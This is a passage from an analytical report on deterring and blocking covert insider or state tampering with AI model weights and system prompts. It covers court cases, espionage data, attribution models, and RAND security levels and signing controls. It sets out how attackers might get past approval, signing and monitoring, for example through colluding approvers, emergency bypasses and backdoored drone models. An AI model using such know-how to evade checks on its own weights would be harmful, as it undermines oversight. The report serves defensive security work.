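His reputation has also survived. A few days after news of the lawsuit, Yicai reported, a paper on which he was first author won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He had written it with colleagues in the same ByteDance department. Investors have since valued his new company at $200 million, and former ByteDance employees have joined it. The prize was for research done before the scandal, and few interns are that talented. But informal penalties depend on other people being willing to impose them, and when AI researchers are scarce,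 investors and employers may overlook a great deal. An engineer who follows the industry news will expect milder consequences for tampering than a lawyer reading the contract would.

### The engineer who deleted 89 terabytes

A second case, from the same city and summer, ended very differently, with the conviction of an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes what prosecutors call Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. In September 2024, Wang used an account that should no longer have worked to log in to servers his department had stopped using, and deleted another department's files. He then went home, and maintenance staff noticed only 17 hours later, by which time 89 terabytes were gone, including training material and models under development.

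Wang said he thought the files were useless. Prosecutors found that he had agreed to let an acquaintance use the company's computing power and wanted to make room for the man's model. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan, and he lost his appeal.

He meant to hide only the private use of the computers. Someone would soon have noticed the missing data, so this was not covert tampering in the strict sense. He had already seen one control fail, because he could still log in to the account after three notices that the department would lose access. That would have suggested to anyone that the company was not paying much attention. He was also using his own account, which should have made him easy to identify, and he seems not to have cared. More than a month later, he told the acquaintance that he would dare to do it again.

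Wang got nearly six years in prison, and Tian had to pay half a million yuan. The damage and the legal charges differed, but neither man could have predicted his penalty with any confidence. Severe punishments imposed this unevenly are unlikely to deter many insiders until several cases are well known, and even then only if people like Wang believe someone will check for tampering.

Both cases came to light because the interference disrupted work, which subtler tampering might not have done.

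### From petty theft to one serious act

The experiments measured small, repeated offences. In the restaurants, the software flagged about $108 of theft a week among some 15 servers, or roughly $7 each. A person who swaps a model's weights may do it only once, for a much larger reward, which changes what a company can learn from the experiments.

The 22% reduction among waiters and the 30% reduction among village officials are reductions in the amount stolen, not in the number of people stealing. In Indonesia, the missing share fell at every level of corruption, as one would expect if many people each stole a little less. But an employee tempted to swap a model's weights either does it or doesn't, so a check that makes thousands of people slightly more honest might not change any decision about tampering.

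Repeat offenders also learn about the risk as they go. A waiter who steals hears when a manager confronts a colleague, and he can steal less for a month to see what happens. A tamperer, by contrast, makes a single decision based mostly on hearsay. If he underestimates the checks, he will be caught and punished, but the checks will have failed to deter the tampering.

Repetition also raises the real risk of being caught. If the software has a 5% chance each week of catching a waiter who steals, it has a 93% chance of catching him at least once over a year of weekly thefts. Someone who sabotages a single training run faces that 5% chance only once. An altered model left in service for a year faces repeated risk, as the waiter does, because every routine comparison of hashes could expose it. The experiments are therefore a better guide to subversion that has to last than to a quick act of sabotage.

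Many waiters stole even though they risked their jobs for a few dollars, a far worse gamble than that of the insider in the earlier example, who would lose three times what he hoped to gain. Perhaps they had learned that managers rarely dismiss anyone, or perhaps they gave it little thought. An engineer planning a weight swap has more reason to think it through, and a well-paid job to lose, so he may respond more strongly to a credible check than the waiters did. But careful planning also leads him to look for routes that nobody checks, as Olken's village officials may have done when they hired their relatives.

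The finding that carries over best is that people respond to the expectation of exposure even when little formal punishment follows, provided they think a check can identify them. The percentages don't carry over, so no company should use a figure such as 22% or 30% to estimate how many potential tamperers its monitoring deters.

### What grievance changes

The thieves in these experiments wanted money, whereas Tian said he wanted to get even. Disputes like his arise partly from how companies treat their staff. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* reports a field experiment with more than 80 call-centre workers. Paying workers according to how they ranked against each other raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but it also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers. AI researchers who compete for limited computing time are in a similar position,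 although the experiment can't show how many of them would commit sabotage.

The satisfaction of revenge counts as part of the benefit, so a grievance raises B. It can also lower the sanction, because dismissal doesn't deter an employee who has already resigned or expects to lose his job next week. Revenge is often complete as soon as the damage occurs, so detection that would be early for a subverter can be too late for a saboteur. For example, finding the cause of a colleague's failed training run within an hour doesn't take away the saboteur's satisfaction.

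These effects add up quickly. In the earlier example, a 28% chance of early detection was enough to deter the insider. If he keeps his gains even when detected, the required chance rises to 40%. If he is also about to leave and the sanction matters half as much to him, it rises to 79%. Doubling the benefit as well pushes it above 100%, so no amount of detection will deter him. These inputs are also invented, but no single change is extreme.

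This calculation assumes that the insider weighs the risk of being caught. A person acting in anger may not, in which case a higher chance of detection won't deter him until he has calmed down. Settling a dispute over computing time can remove the motive, and ending an employee's access before telling him that he has lost his job removes the opportunity. For staff with a serious grievance, these measures are likely to prevent more sabotage than better detection would.

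## How states and their recruits differ from ordinary offenders

The waiters and village officials in the last section acted for themselves. When an employee works for a foreign intelligence service, the service plans for him, pays him, and sometimes gets him out of the country. It can also keep operating if it loses him. Discovery has different consequences for each of these attackers, and some of them are much harder to discover than others.

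| | Aggrieved employee | Recruited employee | State service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | Often short, because the grievance is fresh | Years | Years, outlasting any one agent |
| Skill | Knows the systems he works on | The same, plus the service's training and tools | Very high, with specialist teams |
| Number of attempts | Usually one, or a short series | Many small steps, until someone stops him | Many, against several companies |
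| Knowledge of the defences | Good for his own team's checks | The same, and the service can tell him what to look for | Whatever intruders and recruits find out |
| What detection costs | Job, reputation, perhaps liberty | The same, usually with a longer sentence | Access, tools, agents, diplomatic trouble |
| Who can punish | Employer and courts | Employer and courts, unless he escapes abroad | Other governments |

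These entries are judgments, based partly on the threat profiles by Banerjee and Aarne and partly on the spy cases below. According to Banerjee and Aarne, employees know where the monitoring has gaps, which an outside service has to find out. The service can get that knowledge by recruiting an employee. Even a rich service has a limited number of zero-days (software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about), and it may not want to use one up on a minor target.

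A cheap operation can fail for years before a state has much reason to stop it. Banerjee gives the example of Russia's Pravda network, which consists of about 150 websites that have published millions of articles designed to attract AI companies' web crawlers. He found no good evidence that the articles have entered training data and changed any model's behaviour.

### What convicted spies wanted

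*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) studies 209 people, most of them convicted, using a database of American spies that a US Defense Department research centre has kept for about 30 years. The people studied took or passed on information and did not tamper with anything, so their cases are more useful for learning who betrays an employer, and for how long, than how tampering is discovered.

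Among the 67 spies who began in 1990 or later, money was the only or main motive for 37%, down from 63% in the 1980s. Loyalty to another country or cause followed at 35%, and grievance came third at 15%. The researchers had to judge motives from published sources, and Herbig warns that spies tend to justify themselves after their arrest.

Grievance ranks third, but it played at least some part for 20 of the 67. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, was unhappy with his retirement terms and took a cache of classified Navy documents when he left. He then offered them for $100,000 to undercover FBI agents. An aggrieved employee may later become a recruit, so an intelligence service has good reason to look for recruits among resentful employees.

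Few of the recent spies made much money. Of the 50 for whom Herbig had payment data, 68% had received nothing. Across all periods, the authorities stopped about half of the unpaid spies before they could deliver anything, and another quarter acted out of conviction or loyalty and didn't ask for payment. A company therefore can't estimate the benefit to a recruit from the size of the likely bribe. Someone who is helping a country he cares about may accept a risk that would deter a person who only wanted a second income.

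### How long they lasted

Of the 209, 155 passed information to someone. About three-quarters of those continued for at least a year, and 36% for five years or more. John Walker, a Navy radioman, spied for about 20 years.

If discovery had ended all these careers, the chance of discovery would have been about 25% in the first year and about 17% in each of the next four. The true figures must be lower, because some spies stopped for their own reasons and were discovered only later, and the data leave out spies who have not been discovered. Herbig says such spies undoubtedly exist, but nobody knows how many, so the database can't show what share of spies get caught.

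The missing cases also distort the trend. The share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37% of those who began before 1980 to 26% in the 1980s and 18% since 1990. Herbig calls this heartening, but the database ends in 2015, so someone who started in 2012 could not have completed five years by then, and someone who started in 2000 and was still undetected would not appear. Several earlier spies, such as Marta Velazquez, came to light only after 2008. Some of the fall may be real, but these figures can't show how much.

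Volunteers outnumbered recruits by 120 to 87. Foreign intelligence services recruited only 57 of the 87, and friends and relatives recruited the rest. A volunteer has to find a buyer, and American counterintelligence watches for people who try. The FBI watches the entrances of embassies that volunteers are likely to approach, and its agents also pose as buyers. Brian Orr, a computer engineer who had worked on the network that controls military satellites, sold two thumb drives of data for $5,000 to an undercover agent who he thought represented China.

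Covert tampering often avoids this risk. An employee who alters a model for his own reasons doesn't need to find a customer, and a recruited employee already has one. Stings like those that caught Charlton and Orr will therefore do less to protect AI companies than military secrets.

Surveillance and tips made up about three-fifths of the known methods of detection, although Herbig cautions that the authorities often keep the details vague, or even falsify them, to protect their sources. Some cases were discovered without any help from the employer's own checks. Prosecutors said that Hassan Abujihaad, a Navy signalman, had sent a battle group's planned route to the publishers of a jihadist website in London. A raid on one publisher's house uncovered the plan on a disk, and the FBI arrested Abujihaad in 2007, about six years after the voyage. An intelligence agency with a source inside a state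 might likewise be the first to tell an AI company that the state has tampered with its model.

Companies also need to look beyond the people with formal access. Of the spies who began after 1989, 44% held no current security clearance. They relied on accomplices, memory, theft, lies or documents they had kept from earlier jobs.

### Eleven years of opinion papers

One of Herbig's cases shows how a recruiter can get around a person's fear of exposure. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who had grown up in Taiwan, had a contact in China who worked for the Chinese government. In the late 1990s, Kuo met James Fondren, a recently retired Air Force officer, at their country club. Kuo suggested that Fondren write opinion papers for the contact, whom he described as a friend in Hong Kong who worked in academia.

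Fondren wrote 30 papers between 1997 and 2008, for $800 to $1,500 each. In 2001 he returned to government work at the Washington office of the US military's Pacific Command and regained his Top Secret clearance. The contact wanted more sensitive material, and some papers came to include classified information. Prosecutors later called them "thinly disguised regurgitations of classified military reports".

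At those rates Fondren earned between $24,000 and $45,000 in total. If he valued his career and freedom at $1 million, a 4.5% chance of exposure over the whole eleven years should have deterred him. Either he thought the chance was smaller, or he never thought of his work as a gamble. The first paper was harmless consulting, and each later one was only slightly worse than the one before.

In 2006 Kuo met a second source, Gregg Bergersen, who analysed weapons sales at the Pentagon and hoped to become a consultant. Kuo told Bergersen that his information would go to Taiwan, and paid for trips to Las Vegas and for Bergersen's gambling there. A hidden camera later filmed Kuo putting a bundle of banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket in return for a look at a classified report. Bergersen showed him the report even though he worried that he would go to jail if anyone found out.

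A company's warnings about prison sentences for espionage might not have deterred either man in time, because neither started with anything that looked like espionage. A recruiter might approach an AI researcher in the same way, by offering to pay for an opinion on training methods. A rule requiring staff to report outside consulting would be more likely to expose the approach at that stage.

Kuo also sent messages to China through a courier, a woman who worked in his furniture shop and was a Chinese intelligence officer. The court papers identified Kuo's contact only as "PRC official A", based in Guangzhou and Hong Kong. American courts could punish the Americans who helped this official, but not the official himself.

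### Whether naming a state deters it

Governments have argued for years about how to deter people like the official in Guangzhou and the states they serve. In 2010 William Lynn, then the US deputy secretary of defense, observed that a computer virus, unlike a missile, generally doesn't come with a return address. A year later Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, told Congress that casually applying deterrence to cyberspace was "a recipe for failure".

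A threat deters less when the culprit is uncertain, as the earlier formulas showed. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) cites Joseph Nye and Jon Lindsay, among others, for this point. The dispute is over what to do about that uncertainty.

One way to deter states is to get better at attributing attacks. The Defense Department's 2015 cyber strategy treated attribution as fundamental to deterrence, and Leon Panetta, an earlier defense secretary, had warned aggressors that the United States could locate them. Another way is to make stronger threats. A bipartisan group of senators told the president that the lack of clear consequences invited attacks, and in 2018 the Trump administration said it might respond to a cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Its defense strategy that year focused on China and Russia.

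Baliga and colleagues think each answer is partly wrong, because both treat deterrence as separate contests between the defender and each adversary. When the defender isn't sure who attacked, how it treats one suspect affects all the others. Alexander Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always retaliated first against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

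### A model with several suspects

The model has several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack. If it attacks, it gains a benefit x, which only it knows, and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it.

The defender then sees some evidence, which may show nothing unusual. That evidence can mislead the defender by suggesting an attack when there was none, failing to reveal a real one, or pointing to the wrong attacker.

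The defender gains y by retaliating against the guilty party and loses 1 − y by retaliating against an innocent one, where y is less than 1. It therefore retaliates against a suspect only if it thinks the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. An attacker attacks only if its gain from attacking, x, is greater than the resulting increase in its chance of suffering retaliation.

If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender will suspect that attacker more, and the others less, whenever it notices an attack. The others then face less retaliation for anything they do, so they attack more often too. This escalation is limited because suspicion depends on how active each attacker is compared with the others. If all of them became twice as active, each would be at least as suspect as before.

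Baliga and colleagues use an invented example to show how better detection can make matters worse. Iran is the defender, and in each round Israel, Saudi Arabia or nobody is able to attack, with equal probability. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure of the culprit. It then improves its detection and notices Israeli attacks it used to miss, but those attacks look like Saudi ones.

| Attack by | Iran misses it | It looks Israeli | It looks Saudi |
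|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel, after the improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi Arabia, throughout | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the improvement, Israel attacks in 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50%, each holding back when it has little to gain. At those rates, an attack that looks Israeli has a 76% chance of being Israeli, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate. An attack that looks Saudi can only be Saudi.

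After the improvement, an attack that looks Saudi is more likely to be Israeli. At the old rates of attack, the probability that Saudi Arabia is guilty drops to 38%, so Iran can no longer retaliate against it. With no retaliation to fear, Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Iran can then be only 62% sure that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli, so it stops retaliating against Israel too, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity. The chance of an attack in any round rises from 43% to 67%, even though Iran has become better at noticing attacks.

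The example is finely balanced, with 76% certainty against a threshold of 75%. It proves that better detection can backfire, but not how often it does. The result also depends on the new detections making Israeli attacks look like Saudi ones, which spoiled evidence that used to be clear. If Iran could have kept the new detections separate from its other evidence, they could not have weakened deterrence in this model.

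Conclusive evidence can backfire in a similar way. In a second example, North Korea is the only suspect, and the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Koreans use. Finding the code proves their guilt, but it appears in only a quarter of their attacks. When it is missing, the United States is more inclined than before to suspect a false alarm, so it retaliates less often. North Korea then raises its rate of attack from 25% to 33%.

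The table below lists the model's main results. Its right-hand column gives possible equivalents at an AI company, which Baliga and colleagues do not discuss.

| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on deterrence | Possible equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| It detects attacks it used to miss and always identifies the culprit | Stronger | Logs that tie each newly detected change to one person |
| It detects more attacks of every kind, and they are as easy to attribute as before | Stronger | Comparing hashes on every machine instead of a sample |
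| It raises fewer false alarms | Stronger | Alarms that ignore routine software updates |
| It no longer notices attacks that it could not pin on the real culprit | Stronger | None that a company would want |
| It detects more attacks, but they resemble somebody else's | Can be weaker | A check that finds intrusions made with widely shared tools |
| It gets conclusive proof in some cases where it would have retaliated anyway | Can be weaker | Learning to recognise one service's private tools |

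The fourth row sounds absurd for an AI company because the model leaves out most of what a company gains from detection. In the model, the defender suffers the full harm of an attack whether or not it notices, and detection only helps it choose whom to punish. A company that finds altered weights can also restore the approved ones. In the first example, if detecting an attack had cancelled its benefit, Israel would have gained nothing from attacking an Iran that noticed every attempt, even if Iran never retaliated. The warning about better detection therefore applies to deterrence by punishment and doesn't justify leaving altered weights in service.

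The same logic may apply inside a company. Suppose one engineer has complained openly about his manager and another is secretly working for a foreign service. If someone tampers with the weights, suspicion will fall on the first engineer, and the second may count on that. The ByteDance intern, after all, blamed another intern. Settling the first engineer's grievance would remove both his motive and the recruit's cover.

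### Choosing whom to threaten

In the model, a government does better if it commits to a retaliation policy in advance than if it decides after each attack, and every attacker then attacks less. The best policy still doesn't retaliate harder every time, because once a government has deterred most attacks, weak evidence of one is more likely to be a false alarm. Threats work best on a state whose attacks are easy to attribute, or one that is close to deciding against an attack, so the government should not reserve them for the most aggressive state.

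Adding a weaker form of retaliation can also undermine deterrence. A government that isn't sure of the culprit may choose it over the severe response it would otherwise have used, and attackers will expect that. For example, if officials can always respond to tampering with an AI model by issuing a public statement, they may settle for that. In Baliga and colleagues' theoretical model, adding a more severe option always strengthens deterrence, although they acknowledge that the model omits some objections to nuclear threats, such as the danger of making first use seem normal.

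In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky recommend acting firmly when the evidence is good and accepting that nobody can deter or answer every attack. Governments may also benefit from signalling how hard they could retaliate. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) found that such signals can sometimes deter an attacker when the defender can't be sure of the culprit.

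An AI company can't impose sanctions or expel diplomats, but it can give its government evidence of tampering. Whether that evidence deters a foreign intelligence service depends on what the service expects the government to do with it.

### What happened in practice

Stuxnet is the nearest well-documented parallel to a state tampering with an AI model. Banerjee notes that this computer worm is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site while showing the operators normal readings. The sabotage went on for more than a year, and according to Baliga and colleagues, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs.

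Iran's own monitoring failed to detect the worm. European security researchers eventually found it because it had spread to computers all over the world, but by then the attackers had done a good deal of damage. If altered weights stayed on one company's machines, outsiders would have much less evidence to examine, though they could still study the model's answers.

Russia's operations are a better test of whether naming a state changes its behaviour. After data was stolen from the Democratic National Committee in 2016, suspicion first fell on Guccifer 2.0, supposedly a lone Romanian hacker. American authorities later concluded that Russian security agencies had invented him as cover. They also said that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses to attack the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. In 2019 the National Security Agency reported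 that Russian hackers had used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East.

Exposure did not end these operations. But disguises take work, and a state that didn't mind being named would have no reason to use them. Most likely, attribution hurt Russia enough to make it hide behind other countries, but not enough to make it stop. Any operations Russia considered and dropped would be successes of deterrence, but their number is unknown.

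The choice of disguise also fits the model, which predicts that attackers will imitate states that are already aggressive, or whose attacks are easy to identify, because the defender will readily believe they are guilty. China's reputation has similarly made people quick to suspect it. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* describes the Titan Rain intrusions, in which experts suspected the Chinese government but could not rule out Chinese civilians acting alone or another country posing as China.

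Mistaken attribution can be dangerous. In 1998 the United States blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks that seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and sent a strike team there. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt to hack its voter database. It was a simulated attack that the party's Michigan branch had paid for. Banerjee and Aarne want government teams to run similar exercises against AI companies, so someone at each company will have to know which intrusions are tests.

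A company that suspects a foreign state of altering its model should expect this kind of confusion, and espionage data suggest the problem may have worsened. In the early Cold War, 83% of the secrets that American spies passed or tried to pass were meant for the Soviet Union or its allies, so investigators could usually guess the recipient. Since 1990, Russia's share has been 12%, and recipients in Asia and the Middle East have accounted for about half.

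### What exposure costs a state

Even a state that no court can reach loses access when a victim finds its operation. An intruder who has been reading a company's files for a year has to find another way in, and the company will be watching for him. He may also lose his tools, since investigators can study his software and warn other potential victims. This is a serious loss for an intelligence service that was using the same zero-day elsewhere.

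Agents are harder to replace. When the FBI uncovered Kuo's network, his contact in China lost Kuo, both of his American sources and the courier, after roughly a decade of cultivating them. Such losses also discourage recruits who hear about them.

Diplomatic damage is less certain, because sanctions and retaliation hurt some countries more than others. Baliga and colleagues suggest that North Korea may be more aggressive online than the United States partly because it has no technology industry that an opponent could disrupt in return.

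The earlier formulas counted only the harm to an attacker from being identified. A state also loses access and tools when its tampering is detected, even if nobody identifies the state, and a company can cause this loss without any government's help. If this loss came to 50 in the earlier example, the chance of early detection needed to deter the state would fall from 90% to about 61%.

An intelligence service has the most to lose when it has spent years placing someone inside an AI company. It could lose that person the first time they act, so it has good reason to wait until the expected gain justifies the risk.

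## Blocking unauthorised changes, and what blocking leaves undone

A foreign intelligence service that has placed an engineer inside an AI company still has to get altered weights or an altered system prompt into production. After training, a new model goes through storage, approval, signing and release, and the company can put a barrier at each step. Each barrier has a weakness that another can partly cover.

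### From finished training to service

The finished weights are first stored as a file. Anyone with permission to write to that storage could replace the file, so the company should give that permission to very few people. This stops most staff and any intruder who has stolen an ordinary employee's password. RAND's 2024 report on weights proposed caps for companies that want protection against insiders: 100 people who may run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 who may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 who may copy them. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought that unnecessary or impractical.

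Those caps are meant to prevent copying. To prevent tampering, a company needs a separate list of people who can overwrite a finished model. This list can be much shorter, because researchers who study a model only need to read its weights, and those who train it further can save the result as a new file. Limiting write access therefore slows research less than limiting read access does. But it can't stop people on the list from tampering, and an engineer called out at night to repair the storage system may need wide permissions. RAND suggests that permissions expire unless someone renews them, so that emergency access doesn't become permanent.

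A second person has to approve each request to release a model, so a lone employee, or an intruder who controls one account, can't release one. This works less well for weights than for software, because a reviewer can read the changed lines of a program but can't read billions of numbers. The reviewer can only confirm that the model passed its tests and that the file's hash matches the one recorded after training. The hash check can't detect tampering that happened before the hash was recorded.

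The delay may be minutes if a colleague is at his desk, but stricter versions take longer. RAND's measures against insiders include a security review that can considerably delay sensitive actions. To defend against states, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours before approving a change to the code that controls access to the weights. Otherwise, an intruder with access to several employees' devices could propose and approve a change overnight, before anyone else saw it.

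Two approvers who work together can defeat the rule. The US standards agency NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with security staff from AI companies, repeats this advice and requires at least one specially vetted custodian to take part in any operation on the weights. Suppose 20 people can approve releases and two of them work for a foreign intelligence service. If one of the two requests a release and can choose his approver, he will choose his accomplice. If the system picks one of the other 19 at random, the chance that it picks the accomplice is about 5%, but it rises if he can withdraw the request and try again.

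NIST warns organisations to consider the risks of requiring two-person approval where public safety needs an immediate response, while RAND insists that nobody should be able to bypass the requirement. Both positions are reasonable, because a model that starts giving dangerous advice needs fixing at once, but a tamperer could exploit any emergency bypass. A company could let one person on call switch the model off or return to an already approved version, and require two people for anything new. This would stop an attacker from introducing his own version, though he could still restore an old one with a known weakness.

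Once two people have approved the model, the company signs it. A digital signature is a value computed from a file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An attacker who replaces both the weights and the recorded hash can pass a hash comparison, but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. Attackers therefore try to steal such keys. RAND cites a 2023 Ars Technica article on Chinese attackers who had repeatedly benefited from hijacked Microsoft signing keys.

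Dedicated hardware can hold the signing key and sign with it internally, so an intruder can't take the key away. This adds almost no delay to a release. But the device will sign whatever an authorised request presents to it, so an intruder who can send such requests doesn't need the key. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing two-person approval by splitting a secret between two people, though this doesn't help if they collude. A spare key kept for emergencies needs the same protection as the original.

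Finally, the release system checks the signature and refuses unsigned weights or prompts. This stops administrators who can reach the serving machines but can't get anything signed. Signing adds little work for weights, which change only occasionally, but a product team may want to edit a system prompt several times a day. If the company exempts prompts to save time, an insider could still steer the whole service by editing one. Thiergart and colleagues allow only tested and signed code to run near the most sensitive weights, and they ban interactive programming there, so researchers have to run experiments elsewhere. Their signing rules cover code and firmware, so a company would have to extend them to weights and prompts.

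Anyone who can turn off the signature check with an emergency switch can bypass it. So can anyone who controls the machine that performs the check, which is why the company also has to verify what is actually running. An executive who controls the keys, or who can order both approvers to sign, can get past all four barriers.

### RAND's five levels

The number of these measures a company needs depends on which attackers it expects. Most of the field uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

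| Level | Whom the system can probably stop | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access to weights only for relevant staff, with a log |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers; logs that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Two-person approval with no bypass; caps on access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | A 24-hour wait for sensitive changes; hardware protection for logs |
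| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone; complete network isolation, except for models in public service |

SL2 does not cover insider threats, even though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company at SL2 may keep out most hackers and still have little protection from a disgruntled engineer. SL3 protects against such an engineer, but may not protect against an insider helped by a foreign intelligence service.

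RAND's report deals only with theft. Many of its measures also hinder tampering, but its caps on outgoing data, for instance at less than 1% of the weights' size per year, do not.

Later work has begun to include tampering. RAND's extension of the levels to algorithmic secrets was still about confidentiality, but RAND's guide to security controls, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, warns that someone could alter weights as well as steal them, and recommends monitoring which version is in use. However, the guide links every control it lists for deployed weights to a threat of theft. Thiergart and colleagues name integrity as an objective alongside confidentiality and availability, but their building requirements depend on whether a company is mainly worried about theft or also about sabotage.

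RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. They are unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough to resist such an attacker. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies can't reach SL5 alone, because only governments can provide secure sites and counterintelligence support. It adds that companies have too little reason to pay for such protection, since each further layer costs more and much of the benefit goes to the rest of society.

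The lower levels are more realistic. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and many thought that plenty of organisations already had many of those measures. SL3 looks achievable but would disrupt research, because popular software for debugging and studying models breaks its access rules. The experts disagreed deeply about what it takes to stop states. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

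Even if a company reached SL5, someone could still alter the copy of a model that most people use. The isolated network that Thiergart and colleagues describe could protect the original weights very well, but it is for developing, training and using models inside the company, and no part of it is open to the public. A chat assistant like the one used by the finance ministry official would have to run somewhere else.

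### What developers have promised

A company may promise less in its published policy than its security level seems to imply. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has its own scale of AI Safety Levels, separate from RAND's. It activated the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the aim of the security measures as keeping others from illicitly obtaining the weights. Under the policy that defines ASL-3, Anthropic would judge those measures by whether they gave strong protection against non-state attackers trying to steal weights.

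That month Anthropic also narrowed the standard. An earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, so it didn't cover a recruit like the engineer at the start of this section or a skilled employee acting alone. A company may still have defences against insiders its standard excludes, but outsiders can't treat the standard as evidence that it does.

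Anthropic has since adopted a third version of its policy. The announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives misuse and theft of weights, but not alteration, as examples of what the earlier safeguards were for. The 2025 exclusions don't establish what the third version covers, so anyone relying on the company's protection today should check whether the current terms cover insiders and alteration.

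Other developers write their own policies, and *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) concluded that voluntary commitments are likely to produce uneven security across the industry. The paper compared four ways of governing security, drawing on American rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health care and other sectors. It rated only government-enforced standards highly for security, but also rated them the most burdensome for companies. Those standards could require protection against states and against "theft, misuse, or compromise". Until similar standards exist, a customer who wants protection from covert tampering may have to ask for it in a contract.

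### Ten attempts

The thresholds worked out earlier were for a single attempt. Suppose an attacker makes ten independent attempts against a barrier that has a 90% chance of stopping each one. The chance that it stops all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%. To bring that down to 5%, the barrier would have to stop about 99.5% of attempts. RAND similarly warns that its estimates of what attackers can do are for a single operation.

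Real attempts are rarely independent. A working signature check refuses the same unsigned file every time, so ten attempts with that file are no more dangerous than one. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than 65%. The figure is most useful for barriers that depend on people, such as tired reviewers who each have a small chance of approving something they shouldn't.

One remedy is to add layers of security. RAND calls for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If two layers each stop 90% of attempts independently, 1% get past both, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds falls to about 10%. This calculation fails if one administrator account controls both layers, because an attacker then needs only that account.

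The other remedy is to detect blocked attempts. Suppose the company detects some of them, and each time it finds the attacker and removes his access before he can try again. The next table shows how much this helps if he would otherwise make ten attempts against the original barrier.

| Share of blocked attempts noticed | Chance that one succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| A fifth | 34% |
| Half | 18% |
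| Nine-tenths | 11% |
| All | 10% |

Noticing half of the failed attempts is almost as effective as noticing all of them, and the benefit grows with the number of attempts. If half are noticed, the attacker's chance of success stays at about 18% however long he keeps trying, whereas he will eventually get through a barrier that nobody watches. The company can remove an insider fairly easily once it knows who he is, but a foreign state may lose one stolen account and return with another, so the table understates a state's chance of success.

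To notice blocked attempts, the company has to record and investigate every refused file, rejected approval and denied request for access. Most will be honest mistakes, such as an engineer forgetting to have a release signed. Colleagues can also notice warning signs. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. RAND also suggests honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that no employee has any reason to open, although many experts consider them ineffective.

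Telling staff about this monitoring may prevent some attempts. At SL3, RAND recommends telling employees that the company monitors their interactions with the weights, in order to deter them. It also suggests warning them that the company will prosecute tampering aggressively, and having them sign a statement about it.

### When one success is enough

Detection adds a lot to a barrier, but it can't replace one where a single successful attack does irreversible harm. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone backdoored to spare any target showing a particular visual marker. Investigators might establish after the battle who altered the drone's model and when. The army could then repair its other drones, but it would already have lost whatever that one failed to protect.

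Suppose an attacker who isn't afraid of exposure makes one attempt, and success would cause 1,000 units of harm. One company runs no checks but has a barrier that stops 90% of attempts. Another has no barrier, but its checks always detect tampering after an hour and stop it immediately.

| How the harm occurs | Expected harm with the barrier | Expected harm with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 1,000 hours | 100 | 1 |
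| All in the first minute | 100 | 1,000 |

The checks are a hundred times better than the barrier if the harm builds up over six weeks, but they prevent none of the harm if it all happens in the first minute.

A company can use this difference to decide where delays are justified. Weights for a military customer, or for a model that will help train its successor, can wait a day for a second approver. An ordinary change to a chat assistant's system prompt could go to a small share of users with one person's approval, but require a second signature before it reaches everyone else.

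## Checking that the approved weights and software are the ones running

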